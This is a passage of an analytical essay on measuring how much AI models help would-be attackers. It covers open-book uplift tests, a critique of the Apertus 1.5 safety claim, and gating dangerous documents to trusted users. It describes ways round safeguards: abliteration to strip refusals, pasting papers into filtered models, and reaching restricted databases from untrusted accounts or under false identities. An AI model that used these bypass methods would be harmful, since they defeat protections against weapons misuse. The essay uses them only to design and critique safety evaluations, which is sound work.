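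A developer may have a high open-book score but no uplift study, because human trials are slow. It can't claim the model is unable to do the task, because the model has just done it, but it also hasn't shown that the model adds danger. To release the model, it needs a different argument, based on a tested safeguard or on evidence that people with the same documents do about as well without the model.

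### Could people use the search tool themselves?

O'Brien and colleagues make an argument of that second kind in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. They suggest that when an attacker can give a model a search tool, the model probably provides limited uplift because the attacker could use the tool directly. This is plausible for someone who would understand the results. A microbiologist who wants to know the temperature at which yeast dies can look it up in a minute and hardly needs a chatbot.

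A beginner with the same search engine, by contrast, may not know which of ten pages to trust, how to combine a temperature from one page with a cooling time from another, what a technical term means, or what to change when the second culture fails too. If a model can work these things out, it could provide a lot of uplift without supplying any fact that the search engine couldn't.

Several studies support the objection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a RAND red-team exercise that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. OpenAI's 2024 study also found no significant gain over using the internet alone. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

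The more recent 2025 laboratory trial found no uplift, although its result does not rule some out. Hong and colleagues describe a companion survey in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12.0% of the internet group and 27.0% of the model group to complete the central tasks, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

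The desk-based study by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence for the reply. If the footnote were right, novices with only a search engine would score about as well as novices who also had models. On the hardest virology questions, however, those with only a search engine did little better than guessing, while those who also had models gave more than five times as many correct answers.

Models brought no benefit on the one task in that study for which both groups received the published paper, which hints at the opposite. If that result held up, the objection would be weak for someone with only a search engine and fairly strong for someone who already has the paper.

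How much a model helps also depends on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university biology training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new abilities. The review recommends separate measures for acquiring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. Those measures would do much to settle this dispute, because the objection is mostly about acquiring information, while the reply is mostly about the other four.

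*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real" uplift, which includes passing on the tacit knowledge behind practical skill. Search engines convey tacit knowledge poorly, so the objection has less force here. This strengthens the reply only if models convey it better, and the laboratory trial gives little sign that the mid-2025 models did.

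Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since changed his mind. In an autumn 2026 post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), he quotes the footnote and says he had given too much weight to "the chatbot era of Summer 2025". He writes that he still gets "tremendous uplift" even though he knows how to code. By the footnote's reasoning, he should gain little, because a programmer already has the documentation and a search engine.

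This is one person's experience, but it suggests why the footnote may no longer hold. A chatbot gives advice that a person has to carry out, whereas an agent can read the documentation, write the program and test it. In the invented yeast example, handing the whole task to an agent would raise the uplift from 15 points to about 50. The change matters most for work on a computer, including cyberattacks, because laboratory work still needs a person to do the physical steps unless a robot can do them.

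### The Apertus claim about the web

These distinctions affect a published safety claim about Apertus 1.5, a pair of open-weight models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They conclude that none of the instructions they examined contained enough information for assembly at home or added anything that was not already on the web.

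The testing had several strengths. The team altered the models to remove refusals, a technique called "abliteration", so a low result couldn't simply reflect a safeguard. The testers used multi-turn conversations in five languages. The team also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against such weapons, but the report includes no separate findings from the laboratory.

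The claim is narrower than the list of weapons suggests. The team assumed an attacker working at home, so it left out biological weapons, which require specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, whose components are hard to obtain and assemble. It considers tests for these weapons important for frontier models but not a main concern for a medium-sized one. The conclusion about the web therefore does not cover biology, where most of the evidence on supplied documents comes from.

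"Nothing beyond the web" is also an easy standard for this model to meet. The project trained Apertus only on openly available data, so almost any correct fact it can recall has been public somewhere. A model could meet the standard and still save a novice weeks of reading, for instance by gathering facts from ten obscure pages and putting them in order.

Elsewhere in the report, the team describes the comparison as one with "a shallow web search output". This is a stricter standard, because a model would fail it by revealing something that only a long search would find. How strict it is depends on who searched. A specialist's quick search might find pages that a novice would miss, which would make the model look less useful than it is. The report doesn't describe the searchers or how long they spent.

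For cyberattacks, the team uses a different baseline, noting that Apertus is much less useful than other common open-weight models. Zhang warns that judgements about added risk can mislead without a shared baseline. A model could satisfy one of the claims "no more than the web", "no more than a quick search" and "less than other models" without satisfying the others.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the test seems to have been closed-book. The attacker in the team's scenario seeks knowledge "by prompting the model", and the description of the test mentions no documents for the model to read. Yet Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability rather than its alignment. This is an inability argument, and conclusion 1 applies to it.

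Apertus 1.5 can also take in 262,144 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long textbook and four times its predecessor's limit. On RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.7% with about 8,000 tokens and 45.6% with about 256,000. It may therefore struggle with a whole textbook, but a user could avoid most of that difficulty by pasting in a single well-chosen paper.

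Xu and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* for the point that users can remove an open model's refusals, so a developer must test what the model can do without them. *Deep Ignorance* also gives an equally good reason to test with documents. The team could start by giving the abliterated models harmless chemistry problems with and without the relevant papers. If the papers raised the score greatly, a restricted test with specialists would be worth running. To show that the models give people no extra help, the team would also have to compare people using the web alone with people using the web and Apertus.

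The published test doesn't cover Apertus with documents supplied, but that doesn't make the release unsafe. Apertus is weaker than many models that anyone can already download, and supplying documents might not change the result.

### Knowledge bases for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues also see a benefit in models that know little about a dangerous topic but can read about it. A company that keeps its model's weights private could move material with both beneficial and harmful uses out of the training data and into a separate database, then connect the model to that database only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full help, while an anonymous user would get a model with little knowledge of the subject.

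The policy wouldn't work for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloaded it could attach their own database. Even with a private model, an untrusted user can paste text into the conversation. A test of the policy therefore has to run the model with the documents such a user could find, as well as with none.

Suppose a filtered model answers 10% of a set of specialist yeast questions alone, 50% with papers that an untrusted user has found, and 70% with the company's database. Withholding the database would lower the score by 20 points for a misuser who looks for papers, and by 60 points for one who doesn't. If the database held only public papers, most of the 20-point difference would come from how the company selected and organised them. If it held unpublished data, a misuser might be unable to make up the difference however much they searched.

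The company would also have to check that trusted users do about as well with the filtered model and the database as with an unfiltered model and the same database. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* came close to this, but the gap might be larger on harder questions that depend on background knowledge.

Circuit breaking would make the policy safer by stopping an untrusted user's model from using pasted papers, but it would also stop a trusted user's model from using the database, which conflicts with the policy's purpose. The company would need to build and test two versions of the model, one with circuit breaking and one without.

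Finally, testers should try to reach the database from an untrusted account. They could ask the model to search it, look for passages carried over from another user's session, or apply for trusted status under a false identity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring altogether. The 70% score in the example applies to them and to anyone who steals a trusted account, so the company should also test the trusted version and publish its score.
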